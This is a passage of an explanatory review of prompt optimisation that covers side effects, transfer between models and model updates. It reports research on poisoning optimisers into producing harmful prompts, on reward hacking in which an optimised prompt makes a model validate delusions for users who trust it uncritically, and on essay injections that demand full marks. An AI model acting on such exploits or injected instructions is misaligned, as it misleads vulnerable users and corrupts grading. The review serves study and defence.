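| Unanswerable questions declined | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |
| Reasoning before the JSON object | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

Citations now improved slightly, and no content requirement had a net regression of one point or more. MIPROv2 went from the weakest of the three optimisers to the strongest, so the output limit affected the ranking as well as the side effects.

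The original failures still mattered because, with a 200-token limit, a user would have received no answer to between a seventh and nearly half of the questions, which is worse than a missing citation. But the remedy is a higher limit or a shorter preamble, and a developer who relied on the first set of results might have worked on the citation instructions for weeks. Exact match counted unfinished answers as wrong, but the optimisers kept these prompts because the improvement on the other questions was larger.

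The limit affected unanswerable questions most. With MIPROv2's prompts, 47% of all answers hit the limit, yet the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined fell by 67 percentage points. Presumably the model reasoned for longer when looking for an answer that wasn't there. The search couldn't detect the problem because its training and validation sets contained only answerable questions.

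With 1,024 tokens available, the main remaining side effect was that the model wrote out its reasoning, which broke the instruction to write a JSON object "and nothing else". The model had rarely complied strictly under the seed prompt either, wrapping the object in code-formatting marks on 370 of the 450 test questions. A simple program can strip such marks, but it may fail on several paragraphs of reasoning. Responses also became longer and therefore more expensive. The length that covered nine in ten responses rose from 85 tokens under the seed prompt to between 235 and 355 under the optimised ones.

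The optimised prompt still contained the requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases, but in 27 of those 61 the answers had regressed under the 200-token limit. The optimisers did not cause the regressions by deleting requirements, so finding a rule in an optimised prompt is poor evidence that the model still obeys it.

The study tested one target model and found large effects on only one task. Each search tried between one and ten different prompts, far fewer than GEPA or MIPROv2 normally would. Han and Kim ran the analyses that explain the failures after seeing the results. With so few runs, they could also have missed moderate regressions in the preregistered comparison. A longer search might still damage citations or abstention in ways that a higher output limit doesn't fix.

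### Why two simple gates failed

Han and Kim also tested two methods, which they call gates, for protecting the unscored requirements. To succeed, a gate had to at least halve the new violations while lowering exact match by no more than one point. Neither gate met this standard on the question-answering tasks.

After the search, the selection gate tests the three best candidates on the validation questions and 50 extra unanswerable ones. It accepts only candidates with no net regression on any unscored requirement, and returns the seed prompt if none passes. On HotpotQA, all 21 optimised candidates failed, so the gate returned the seed prompt in all nine runs and the whole gain was lost. On SQuAD 2.0, it accepted an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was between 50% and 61%, compared with 72% to 78% without the gate.

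The rule makes no allowance for chance variation. One changed answer among 150 or more can be enough to reject a candidate, and in three HotpotQA runs the seed prompt itself failed when Han and Kim tested it again. Allowing a small margin would help in such cases. The HotpotQA candidates would still have failed, because their violations at the 200-token output limit were far beyond what chance would explain. A higher limit would probably have let them pass.

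The in-loop gate changes the search itself. An answer that breaks any requirement scores zero, and the optimiser model receives a description of the violation. The results on HotpotQA with the 200-token limit were:

| | GEPA without gate | GEPA with gate | TextGrad without gate | TextGrad with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly valid JSON | 19.2% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Unreadable outputs | 27.5% | 19.0% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
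| Exact match | 53.6% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 37.7% |

The gate made the format much more reliable but lowered exact match by 6 points with GEPA and 14 with TextGrad. MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. The seed prompt broke the strict format rule on more than 90% of questions, so under the gate it started at about 5% on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0. Han and Kim did not establish why MIPROv2 never adopted anything better.

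Gated prompts were still less accurate when the limit was raised to 1,024 tokens. GEPA's prompts scored 54.9% with the gate and 62.2% without it, while TextGrad's scored 42.8% with it and 54.9% without. The gated prompts led to visible reasoning less often, which is a likely reason for the lower scores, though Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately.

Part of the conflict was already in the seed prompt, which set questions that require several facts but left no place to work out the answers. A developer could add a "reasoning" field before the answer in the JSON object, so that the model could reason without breaking the format if the output limit was high enough. This seems a better first step than a gate, although the study didn't include it.

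### Metrics that leave out safety

An unscored requirement can matter much more than a JSON format. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied how tampering with a prompt optimiser's data or scores affects safety. They ran TextGrad for 50 steps on harmful requests, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and using GPT-4.1 as both the target and the optimiser model. On 300 separate harmful requests, they measured how far the rate of harmful answers rose from its starting value to its highest value at any step.

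When the metric was a general helpfulness score, harmful requests alone did no damage. The rate of harmful answers fell by 2 percentage points, because the optimiser model responded to the first batch by instructing the target model to put safety first. When the score rewarded harmful answers but the optimiser model treated it as a measure of helpfulness, the rate rose from 7% to 54%. The optimiser was therefore far more sensitive to tampered scores than to harmful requests, and a second optimiser, Trace, gave a similar result.

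A score that nobody has tampered with can also be unsafe if it leaves safety out. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness score with one for correctness, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 27%. The helpfulness score had apparently favoured harmless answers somewhat, and the correctness score did so much less. This was a severe test, because every training request was harmful and few developers would tune an assistant on such data. But it shows that two reasonable-sounding metrics can have very different effects on safety.

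People without access to the scoring system can also interfere by including text that resembles feedback in their messages. Such text raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.23 when all the training requests were harmful, and by 0.10 when about a tenth were. Marking where each user's message begins and ends, so that the optimiser model could tell it from genuine feedback, cut the rise from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score. Zhao and colleagues also suggest scoring answers with several independent metrics and investigating large disagreements, but they left this for future work.

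Some of the resulting prompts were openly unsafe. One told the model to be as helpful as possible regardless of legal, ethical or safety considerations. Anyone who read it before using it would have seen the problem.

### Reading and editing the prompt

People can read what a prompt optimiser has found, unlike the weights that reinforcement learning changes. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether this makes reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, easier to find and remove. They built three environments with deliberate flaws:

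| Environment | Task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint at a wrong answer | The reward favours following the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to users with false or speculative beliefs | The reward favours agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically |
| Word Chain | Linking words through common phrases, then criticising the result | A judge model marks the work down for flaws that the model admits |

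Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the flaws about as often. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. A clear majority of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent hacking described the exploit. The trained models mentioned it less consistently in all three environments.

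One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy explicitly tells the model to look through its record of past conversations for signs of how the user treats advice. If the user consults professionals and checks facts, the model should "DEBUNK" the user's belief. If the user acts on advice "without review", it should "VALIDATE" the belief and cite covert surveillance or quantum mechanics. The trained models very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

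A language model then deleted the lines that described the exploits. In general, hacking became less frequent and the reward that the search had maximised fell, but the true reward, which measured what the researchers wanted, rose. The search had also found some useful advice, which remained after the exploit was deleted. A shortened version of the sycophancy prompt still included advice to say that there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology and stress, and to make sensible recommendations such as therapy.

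These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Biddulph and Carroll had planted the flaws, so they knew what to look for, and they chose environments where a trained model could exploit the flaw without reasoning about it in writing. In a harder test, the readers of the prompts wouldn't know what the flaw was, or even whether there was one.

An optimiser may also leave an exploit out of the prompt because the target model already uses it without instructions. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, where the model often skipped the self-criticism even before optimisation. The researchers had to make the task's wording stricter before they could use the environment to test whether optimisation taught the model to hide flaws.

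Other text in a prompt can cause the behaviour without describing it. After the deletions, a few prompts still produced some hacking because of leftover phrases. One prompt listed jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and the model then copied answers more often from a fake script in the question. A worked example of the exploit can have the same effect. A person might still find these phrases odd enough to investigate.

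Reinforcement learning may also discover exploits that are hard to put into words. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as the trained model, and nobody knows whether the difference came from ordinary skill or further exploitation. Repeating the prompt search with different random choices would show whether the same exploit keeps appearing, but not whether all the prompts miss a different exploit. This matters mainly to researchers who want to use prompts to find out what training would teach a model. A developer who deploys only the optimised prompt doesn't inherit what another model would have learned in training.

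Reading the prompt would have worked well for catching the fault in APE's rhyming instructions, since an instruction to capitalise a word is obviously wrong for that task. It would have worked less well in Han and Kim's study, where the format rule was still in the prompt but the model no longer followed it. Longer prompts are also harder to check by reading, so Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to remove instructions that don't contribute to the reward.

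A more reliable check is to delete a suspicious line, run the prompt again and see how the results change on both the metric used in the search and an independent measure of what users want, such as people's grades on a sample of answers. If the metric falls but the independent measure rises, the line was probably exploiting the metric. If both fall, the line was useful. If neither changes, the developer can leave the line out and have a shorter prompt to maintain.

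In the swimming-pool example, deleting "Give only the time, price or number" would lower the score without making the answers less useful to visitors, so the developer should correct the answer key or the metric before running another search.

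## Does a prompt optimised for one model help another?

A prompt optimised for one model often helps another, but the effect varies so much that a developer has to measure it for each pair of models. In GEPA's own test, prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini about three-quarters as much as prompts tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. In a larger test of 11 models on one reading task, prompts optimised for other models lowered accuracy slightly on average.

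### How much of a gain carries over

Suppose the swimming pool switches to a new model and keeps its optimised prompt. On the old model, this prompt raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 31 out of 40. The new model gets 30 right with the seed prompt and 32 with the optimised one. The gain has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5, so the retained gain is 25%. In general,

retained gain = [ S_B(p_A) − S_B(p₀) ] / [ S_A(p_A) − S_A(p₀) ]

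where S_M(p) is the test score of model M with prompt p, and p₀ is the seed prompt. A is the source model, for which the search found the prompt p_A, and B is the recipient.

A low figure can be harmless. The new model may reply "not stated" without being told to, which leaves less for the prompt to correct, while the pool still gets its best score so far.

To judge whether a new search would be worthwhile, the developer needs to compare the old prompt's gain on the new model with the gain from tuning a prompt directly on that model. Retained gain doesn't include this comparison. If a new search raised the score to 34 out of 40, a gain of 10 points, the old prompt would already provide half of that gain.

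Both ratios are unreliable when the gain in the denominator is small. A prompt that gains one point on the source and two on the recipient has a retained gain of 200%, but both gains could be luck.

### From Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini

Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini had played no part in the search. The gains over the seed prompt, in percentage points, were:

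| Task | Qwen's prompts on Qwen3 8B | Qwen's prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini | Prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Retained gain | Share of the gain from direct tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 20.00 | 27.67 | 31.00 | 138% | 89% |
| IFBench | 1.71 | 2.04 | 4.93 | 119% | 41% |
| HoVer | 17.00 | 8.34 | 5.34 | 49% | 156% |
| PUPA | 11.03 | 11.48 | 15.90 | 104% | 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.67 | 3.34 | 10.00 | 72% | 33% |
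| LiveBench maths | 3.25 | 1.11 | 5.93 | 34% | 19% |
| Average | 9.62 | 9.00 | 12.19 | 94% | 74% |

The prompts raised scores almost as much on GPT-4.1 Mini as on the model they were written for, and no task got worse. They also beat the prompts that TextGrad, MIPROv2 and Trace had tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini, which raised scores by at most 6.1 points. So in this experiment, using a better optimiser mattered more than tuning on the same model the prompts were tested on.

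However, HotpotQA supplies half of the total. Without it, the average transferred gain is 5.3 points, or 62% of the 8.4 that direct tuning achieved. HotpotQA's seed prompt was bare. If Qwen's prompt, like GPT-4.1 Mini's own, included the instruction to search for whatever was still missing, that would help explain the large transferred gain, because the advice suits any model.

The smaller gains are less certain. On AIME, the transferred prompt produced five more correct answers out of 150. On HoVer, Qwen's prompts did only three points better than GPT-4.1 Mini's own. The HoVer scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test questions. Three points would then be nine answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment also tested only one pair of models, and only transfer from the weaker model to the stronger.

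### Eleven models on one reading task

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested many more pairs of models and got a less favourable result in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of when an open model can stand in for a closed one in research. They ran GEPA separately for each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then tried each model's prompt on every other model. The task was the hardest part of ANLI, a benchmark in which the model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

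Across the 110 pairs of different models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. Moving a prompt from one model to another could have a different effect from moving one the other way.

Each result comes from 400 test questions, and the recipient models gave the same answer as before on about 90% of them. The standard error of a single change is therefore up to about 1.5 points, so a result for one pair means little on its own. The average across pairs is more reliable, although all the pairs share the same questions and 11 prompts.

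Some features of the experiment probably left little improvement to transfer. GEPA ran for only 20 steps per model. The baseline prompt already explained the three possible answers, unlike the bare HotpotQA prompt. And the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the first token, so a prompt couldn't help by making the model reason in writing before answering.

Chlenski and colleagues also looked at which questions a prompt affects, and this is more informative than the change in accuracy. They gave all 11 models the same ten GEPA prompts and measured how far each prompt shifted the model's log-odds, or how strongly it favours one answer over another. If a prompt contained generally useful advice, it should shift different models on roughly the same questions.

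Changing the prompt mostly did not shift different models' answers in the same way. The shifts in one model explained only about 9% of the variation in another's (average r² = 0.092). The figure was about the same for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though their log-odds under any one prompt were very similar (r² = 0.84). Two models can therefore agree on most answers and still respond quite differently to a change of prompt. This finding may not extend to prompts that supply a missing rule, because the prompts tested seem to have done little for accuracy.

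They report, too, that a transferred prompt often pulls the recipient towards the source model's original answers. Their measure is the correlation

r( ℓ_A − ℓ_B , ℓ′_B − ℓ_B )

where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the log-odds of the source and the recipient under the baseline prompt, and ℓ′_B is the recipient's under the source's optimised prompt. The correlation averaged 0.71 when Qwen 2.5 14B was the recipient, but was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

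This is weak evidence that prompts transfer one model's habits to another. The recipient's original log-odds, ℓ_B, are subtracted from both of the quantities being correlated, so any prompt that makes the recipient less extreme will tend to produce a positive correlation, whichever model the prompt came from. A fairer test would check whether the recipient moves closer to the source than to some third model.

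### Science prompts and single questions

*Beyond the Answer* concludes that gains in scientific reasoning often come from heuristics that suit one model and fail on others. The study used a variant of GEPA to tune prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and then ran them on three other models. One task was to write algebra proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The other was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table compares the seed prompt, GEPA's final prompt and a hand-written prompt that asks for step-by-step thinking:

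| Model | Algebra: seed | GEPA | Hand-written | GPQA: seed | GEPA | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (source) | 91.67% | 100.00% | 97.22% | 88.89% | 94.44% | 91.67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.00% | 61.11% | 47.22% | 88.89% | 91.67% | 91.67% |
| GLM 5 | 91.67% | 94.44% | 97.22% | 88.89% | 91.67% | 86.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 52.78% | 80.56% | 80.56% | 83.33% |

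No recipient model did worse with the optimised prompt than with the seed prompt. GPT-5.4 mini gained more on algebra than DeepSeek did, GLM 5 gained a little on both tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed the same. On average, the three recipients retained 56% of the gain on algebra and 33% on GPQA.

The pessimistic conclusion relies on the hand-written prompt beating GEPA's in three of the six cases. But every score in the table is a multiple of 1/36, so each benchmark probably had 36 questions, and the hand-written prompt would have won each of those three cases by one question. The gains are also uncertain, since the largest, GPT-5.4 mini's on algebra, would be four questions.

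The text of the algebra prompt doesn't fit the conclusion very well either. Much of it is about Lean itself, such as which proof commands fail with complex numbers, and isn't specific to DeepSeek. The hand-written prompt includes some of the same advice, in places almost word for word, so the comparison is partly between two versions of the same text.

### Which models' prompts travel well

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* shows more clearly how much transfer varies. Every search started from the sentence "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move" and used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimiser model. For seven of the eight target models, the researchers ran the best optimised prompt unchanged on the other models, three times each, on 559 puzzles. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairs, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two.

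The prompt that most helped other models was optimised for one of the weakest models, Jev 1.13, which picks a move from the list of legal ones instead of writing text. Jev solved 7.3% of the puzzles with the seed prompt. Its optimised prompt improved the scores of all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, rising from 14.5% to 17.6%, which is higher than the 16.3% it averaged with the best of the optimisers that tuned prompts for it directly.

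Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, by contrast, gained the most from optimisation, an average of 7.6 points with its best optimiser, but the prompt optimised for it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. A large gain on the source model is evidently a poor predictor of how the prompt will affect other models.

The contents of the prompts may explain this contrast. Jev can't make formatting mistakes, so a prompt could only have helped it by improving its choice of moves. Flash Lite's best optimiser, SIMBA, produced short prompts in which solved positions made up 78% of the characters. One consists of the seed sentence and three solved positions, with no written advice about chess. A few examples could easily suit one model and distract another. Testing this would require running the advice and the examples separately on several models.

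Jev's prompt strongly affects the totals. Without it, 24 pairs improved and 16 got worse, which is close to an even split. The researchers also picked each prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used to measure transfer, so a prompt that happened to suit those puzzles may have scored well on them with other models too.

Four recipients had at least one statistically significant gain from another model's prompt. With 49 tests at the 5% level, we would expect two or three significant results by chance. One of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave identical answers in every run, so the study counted any improvement as significant. The tests account for variation between runs but not for the choice of puzzles. DeepSeek's 3.1 points amount to about 17 puzzles.

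### What could reconcile the results

An optimised prompt usually contains rules about the task, text that compensates for weaknesses in the model it was optimised for, and details from the training questions. The rules should help most models, but the compensating text may help only the original model, and the details may help only on similar questions.

An early example of the second kind comes from the 2022 paper on APE. Performance dropped considerably when Zhou and colleagues ran instructions chosen for InstructGPT on GPT-3, and vice versa. The instructions chosen for GPT-3 were often unintuitive, but they worked better on it than instructions written by people. The two models treated text differently because InstructGPT had been trained to follow instructions and GPT-3 only to continue text. Today's assistants have all been trained to follow instructions, which may be why recent studies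 mostly find smaller losses.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how details from the questions build up in the prompt. Its method, GRACE, shows the optimiser model three successes and three failures at each step, and accepts an edit only if it improves the validation score. After five rejections in a row, GRACE has the optimiser model shorten the prompt and replace specific instructions with more general ones.

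In one run on a task much like ANLI, three edits raised the validation score from 89.3% to 94.6%. The next edits added narrower rules, such as ones about conditional statements and opinions, and lowered the score. Cutting the prompt to one general sentence restored the score to 94.6%, and a later edit to the shorter prompt raised it to 96.4%. These changes are small, because the scores suggest a validation set of 56 questions, in which each question accounts for about 1.8 percentage points. But they illustrate how a longer prompt can add detail without adding useful advice.

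GRACE's prompts raised the average score on five reasoning tasks from 77.5% to 94.1% on DeepSeek-V3, the model GRACE tuned them for. The gains were smaller on other models, and some scores fell. Shi and colleagues report that GRACE's prompts still transferred better than those of competing optimisers. This fits the idea that general wording transfers better, though other differences between GRACE and its competitors could also explain the result.

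A weak seed prompt is another possible explanation. If the seed leaves out something basic, almost any sensible prompt will improve on it, whichever model it was written for. This would explain the contrast between HotpotQA and ANLI, but not the chess results, where every model started from the same bare sentence and some gained while others lost. A proper test would measure the same transfer against both a bare seed prompt and a careful one. The science study comes closest with its hand-written prompts, but its differences of one question are too small to be useful.

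A model's starting score also limits how much it can gain, since a model that already scores 98% can improve by at most two percentage points. But a low starting score does not guarantee a gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved only half of the algebra theorems and gained nothing from DeepSeek's prompt. GPT-4o Mini solved 6% of the chess puzzles, and none of six optimisers improved its score significantly, even when tuning prompts for it directly. These models may have lacked a skill that no prompt could supply.

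Format problems are a more specific possible explanation. With the seed prompt, 4.9% of Flash Lite's chess moves were illegal or unreadable, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3.8 27B. A prompt that fixed this could raise Flash Lite's score by several points but barely change Qwen's. A prompt can also cause format problems in the model it is transferred to. If it encourages reasoning, a verbose model may hit its output limit before answering, as happened in Han and Kim's experiments. None of the transfer results above separates such failures from wrong answers, so this explanation remains untested.

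Prompts may transfer more easily from weaker models to stronger ones than the other way. The chess study cites earlier work that found this pattern. A strong model should be able to follow instructions simple enough for a weak one, but a prompt tuned on a strong model may assume skills that a weak one lacks. The result of transferring a prompt from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini fits this pattern, as does the success of Jev's prompt.

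The direction of transfer between weaker and stronger models has been tested more than the other explanations, because the chess and ANLI experiments both moved prompts in each direction. Neither experiment supports a firm rule. In the chess experiment, only a few prompts optimised on weaker models beat those optimised directly on a stronger one, and Jev is unusual in ways other than being weak.

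The evidence best supports the general claim that models respond differently to the same prompt. The evidence about why they do so is much weaker. The studies differ in their tasks, seed prompts, optimisers and models all at once, so comparing them can't isolate a cause.

### Defensive prompts on other models

For a safety prompt, poor transfer can matter far more than a few points of accuracy. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that detect prompt injection, which is text hidden in a document to give the model new orders. In the study, a language model grades students' essays, and some students insert instructions to award full marks.

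AEGIS improves attacks and defences in turn:

1. An optimiser model rewrites the attack texts. The program keeps those that best escape detection and raise the mark.
2. The strongest attack then stays fixed while the optimiser model revises the detection prompt. It works from written criticism, much as ProTeGi does, with separate advice on missed attacks and on false alarms.
3. The program scores each detection prompt on both the share of attacks it catches and the share of honest essays it leaves alone, and keeps the best.
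4. The attacker starts again against the new defence, until neither side improves or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

The search used 50 articles written by a GPT model. The test used real coursework from National Taiwan University, with 143 essays that contained injections and 100 that didn't. The program never needs a model's weights or gradients.

On the source model, the final prompt caught 84% of the attacks. On three other models, it caught 98%, 39% and 15%. At the lowest rate, about 122 of the 143 dishonest essays would get through, compared with three at the highest. A developer who tested the prompt only on the source model would not have seen this variation.

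These rates depend on how well each model detected attacks without the optimised prompt, so they don't show how much of the prompt's gain carried over. The prompt helped the model at 15% if that model had started at 5%, but made it worse if it had started at 40%. The model at 98% might have caught nearly every attack with a one-line prompt.

The choice of test essays makes such differences more likely. Liu and colleagues used essays whose injections had already earned full marks from one particular system without being detected. The same injections might never have worked on a different model. How often the receiving model raises false alarms also matters.

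The defensive suffix from robust prompt optimisation, tuned on Llama 2 7B, shows how much the starting rate can change the picture:

| Model | Attack success without suffix | With suffix | Fall in points | Retained gain | Share of successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (source) | 9.7% | 3.2% | 6.5 | | 67% |
| Vicuna 13B | 48.0% | 29.6% | 18.4 | 283% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 18.5% | 8.7 | 134% | 32% |
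| GPT-4 | 19.2% | 15.7% | 3.5 | 54% | 18% |

The suffix removed a much smaller share of successful attacks on Vicuna than on Llama 2, and it was proportionally less effective on every recipient than on the model it was optimised for. Its retained gain was nearly three times as high on Vicuna as on Llama 2 because Vicuna had far more successful attacks to prevent. For a defence, the attack success rate that remains matters most, and on Vicuna it was still almost 30%.

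A developer should therefore test a borrowed safety prompt on the recipient model, using both harmful and harmless inputs, and compare the results with those from the recipient's own seed prompt. This takes very few model calls compared with a search. Running both prompts once on AEGIS's 243 test essays would take 486 calls.

### Translating a prompt for another model

If models differ in consistent ways, it might be possible to learn how to convert one model's prompts into another's. *PromptBridge* (2025) first uses a reflective search to find a good prompt for both the source and the recipient on each of a small set of practice tasks. A language model then works out from these pairs how the recipient's prompts tend to differ from the source's. For a new task, it applies those differences to the source's prompt to write one for the recipient, without another search.

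The paper reports that converting the source model's prompt gives better accuracy than reusing it unchanged. A relative improvement can sound much larger than the absolute gain. If the unchanged prompt scores 20% and the converted one 26%, the relative improvement is 30% but the absolute gain is six percentage points.

Direct reuse is also an easy baseline to beat. A language model that has seen none of the practice pairs could rewrite the prompt for the recipient model, and that alone might help. To show that the learned differences are useful, a method that uses them would have to beat this simpler rewriting.

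Knowing a few general differences between models may not be enough to convert a prompt from one to another. In the ANLI experiment, the same prompt affected different questions in different models. A rule such as "this model works better with shorter instructions" would not capture that. Conversion may work better where models differ in more consistent ways, such as how they format an answer or how much they reason before giving it.

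With five practice tasks, the method also needs ten searches, five on each model, however many prompts there are to move. A developer with three prompts could tune them directly on the new model with three searches. Conversion saves searches only when there are more than ten prompts to move, or more than five if the source model already has tuned prompts for the practice tasks.

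## Do the gains survive a model update, and what restores them?

An optimised prompt usually still works after a model update, but it can lose most of its advantage over a plain prompt. In the most direct test, prompts optimised on GPT-3.5 Turbo kept only 11% to 16% of their average gain on GPT-4o, although their average score rose. A new prompt search can restore a gain, but an ordinary search can delete instructions that still help.

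### A falling score and a lost advantage

With the swimming pool's old model, the seed prompt gets 23 of 40 test questions right and the optimised prompt gets 31. An update could turn out in very different ways:

| | Seed prompt | Optimised prompt | Change in the optimised prompt's score | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 23 | 31 | | 20 points |
| Update 1 | 34 | 34 | +7.5 points | 0 |
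| Update 2 | 20 | 28 | −7.5 points | 20 points |
| Update 3 | 33 | 29 | −5 points | −10 points |

After update 1, visitors get better answers than before, but the seed prompt would do just as well with fewer tokens. Update 2 makes the model worse, but the optimised prompt still helps as much as it did before. After update 3, the model does worse with the optimised prompt than with the seed prompt. Staff who tested only the optimised prompt would blame the new model, although the model gets 33 questions right with the seed prompt.

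The change in score is the sum of two effects:

S_new(p) − S_old(p) = [ S_new(p₀) − S_old(p₀) ] + [ G_new − G_old ]

Here S is the test score, p the optimised prompt, p₀ the seed prompt and G the gain. For update 1, the equation in numbers of questions is 3 = 11 − 8. Most studies of updates run a single prompt on both models, so they measure only the left-hand side and can't separate a change in the model's general ability from a change in the prompt's advantage.

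### From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o

Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, measured both. They optimised prompts for five tasks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran them unchanged on GPT-4o, and compared them with short default prompts on each model. They used two optimisers: PromptAgent, which revises a prompt from written criticism of its errors, and their own method, TRAS, which also tries to preserve whatever is working. They don't specify which of the two wrote the transferred prompts, so the retained gain in the last column is a range. The gains are in percentage points:

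| Task | Test questions | Gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo (PromptAgent) | Gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo (TRAS) | Gain on GPT-4o | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 100 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 30–114% |
| Naming shapes from code | 200 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 3.4 | 11–18% |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 79 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 36–63% |
| Similarity of biomedical sentences | 40 | 37.3 | 45.2 | 2.3 | 5–6% |
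| Whether one statement implies another | 56 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 1.0 | 6–8% |
| Average | | 15.3 | 21.8 | 2.4 | 11–16% |

The average score of prompts written by PromptAgent rose by about 12 points with the new model. The default prompts improved by 25 points, so the advantage of the optimised ones shrank by 13. A developer who tracked only the optimised prompts' score would have seen a large improvement and had no reason to suspect that they now added little over the default.

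GPT-4o probably no longer needed much of what the search had added. With the default prompt on the biomedical task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25.2% and GPT-4o scored 69.9%. Random guessing among the three options would average 33%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have had trouble with the categories or the form of the answer. The optimised prompts also contain details that look like leftovers from training questions. The penguin prompt includes a table of particular penguins and giraffes, and the biomedical prompt includes an instruction to consider nucleotide-binding pockets.

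The transferred prompts did better than the default ones on all five tasks, and each difference was statistically significant over five runs. But the significance tests account for variation between runs, not for the choice of questions, and a gain of 2.3 points on 40 questions is about one more correct answer. Both models are also old, and the change from one to the other was larger than most updates today.

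Davari and colleagues then ran PromptAgent for 15 rounds on GPT-4o, starting once from the old optimised prompt and once from the default prompt:

| Task | Old prompt, unchanged | New search from the old prompt | New search from the default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 74.2% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| Naming shapes | 58.2% | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| Penguin table | 95.8% | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| Biomedical similarity | 72.2% | 76.1% | 76.7% |
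| Implication | 80.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Average | 76.1% | 79.2% | 80.9% |

On three of the five tasks, searching from the old prompt produced a prompt that did worse than the old one. Davari and colleagues attribute this to "instruction loss", in which early edits that fix a few errors overwrite instructions that were still useful. On four tasks, searching from the default prompt produced a better final prompt than searching from the old one, despite the old prompt's initial advantage.

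No comparable test seems to exist for a prompt optimised for truthfulness or safety.

### Updates that change which prompt is best

Other studies have compared hand-written prompts before and after an update. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested several standard techniques on 195 programming tasks. The table gives the number of extra tasks that each technique solved compared with a bare request, averaged over three runs, on the older and then the newer model:

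| Update | Two worked examples | "Step by step" | Right and wrong worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 8.3 → 2.3 | −1.0 → −1.7 | 6.7 → 7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | −4.0 → 1.7 | −2.3 → −1.0 | −3.7 → 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B to Mistral Large | 7.3 → 9.3 | 6.7 → −3.0 | 4.3 → 9.7 |

Between the two GPT models, worked examples retained 28% of their gain, while combining right and wrong examples kept all of its advantage. With Qwen, both kinds of example harmed the older model but helped the newer one. Newer models therefore don't always benefit less from examples. However, the differences are only a few tasks out of 195, and the Mistral pair doesn't represent an ordinary update because Mistral Large is far bigger than Mistral 7B.

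A larger experiment shows that an update can reverse the ranking of two prompts, so a developer who chose between them on the old model could be left with the worse one. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used judge models to rate from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for the rating directly. The other, EXAM, first has the model rate how well the passage answers a fixed set of questions. With GPT-4o Mini, UMBRELA agreed exactly with human ratings on 55.8% of the 2019 test data and EXAM on 39.0%. With GPT-5 Mini, UMBRELA fell to 35.6% and EXAM rose to 45.1%.

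Further training can have a similar effect. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's weights while repeatedly running GEPA on the current version. On 221 difficult fact-checking problems, the trained model scored 21.2% with the prompt that had evolved alongside it and 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the original model. A second model, trained without GEPA, scored 16.4%, and running GEPA afterwards raised this to 19.3%. The older prompt was thus a poorer fit for the changed weights, but the experiment didn't include a seed prompt on the same weights, so it doesn't establish whether the older prompt was better than no optimisation.

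### One prompt on successive models

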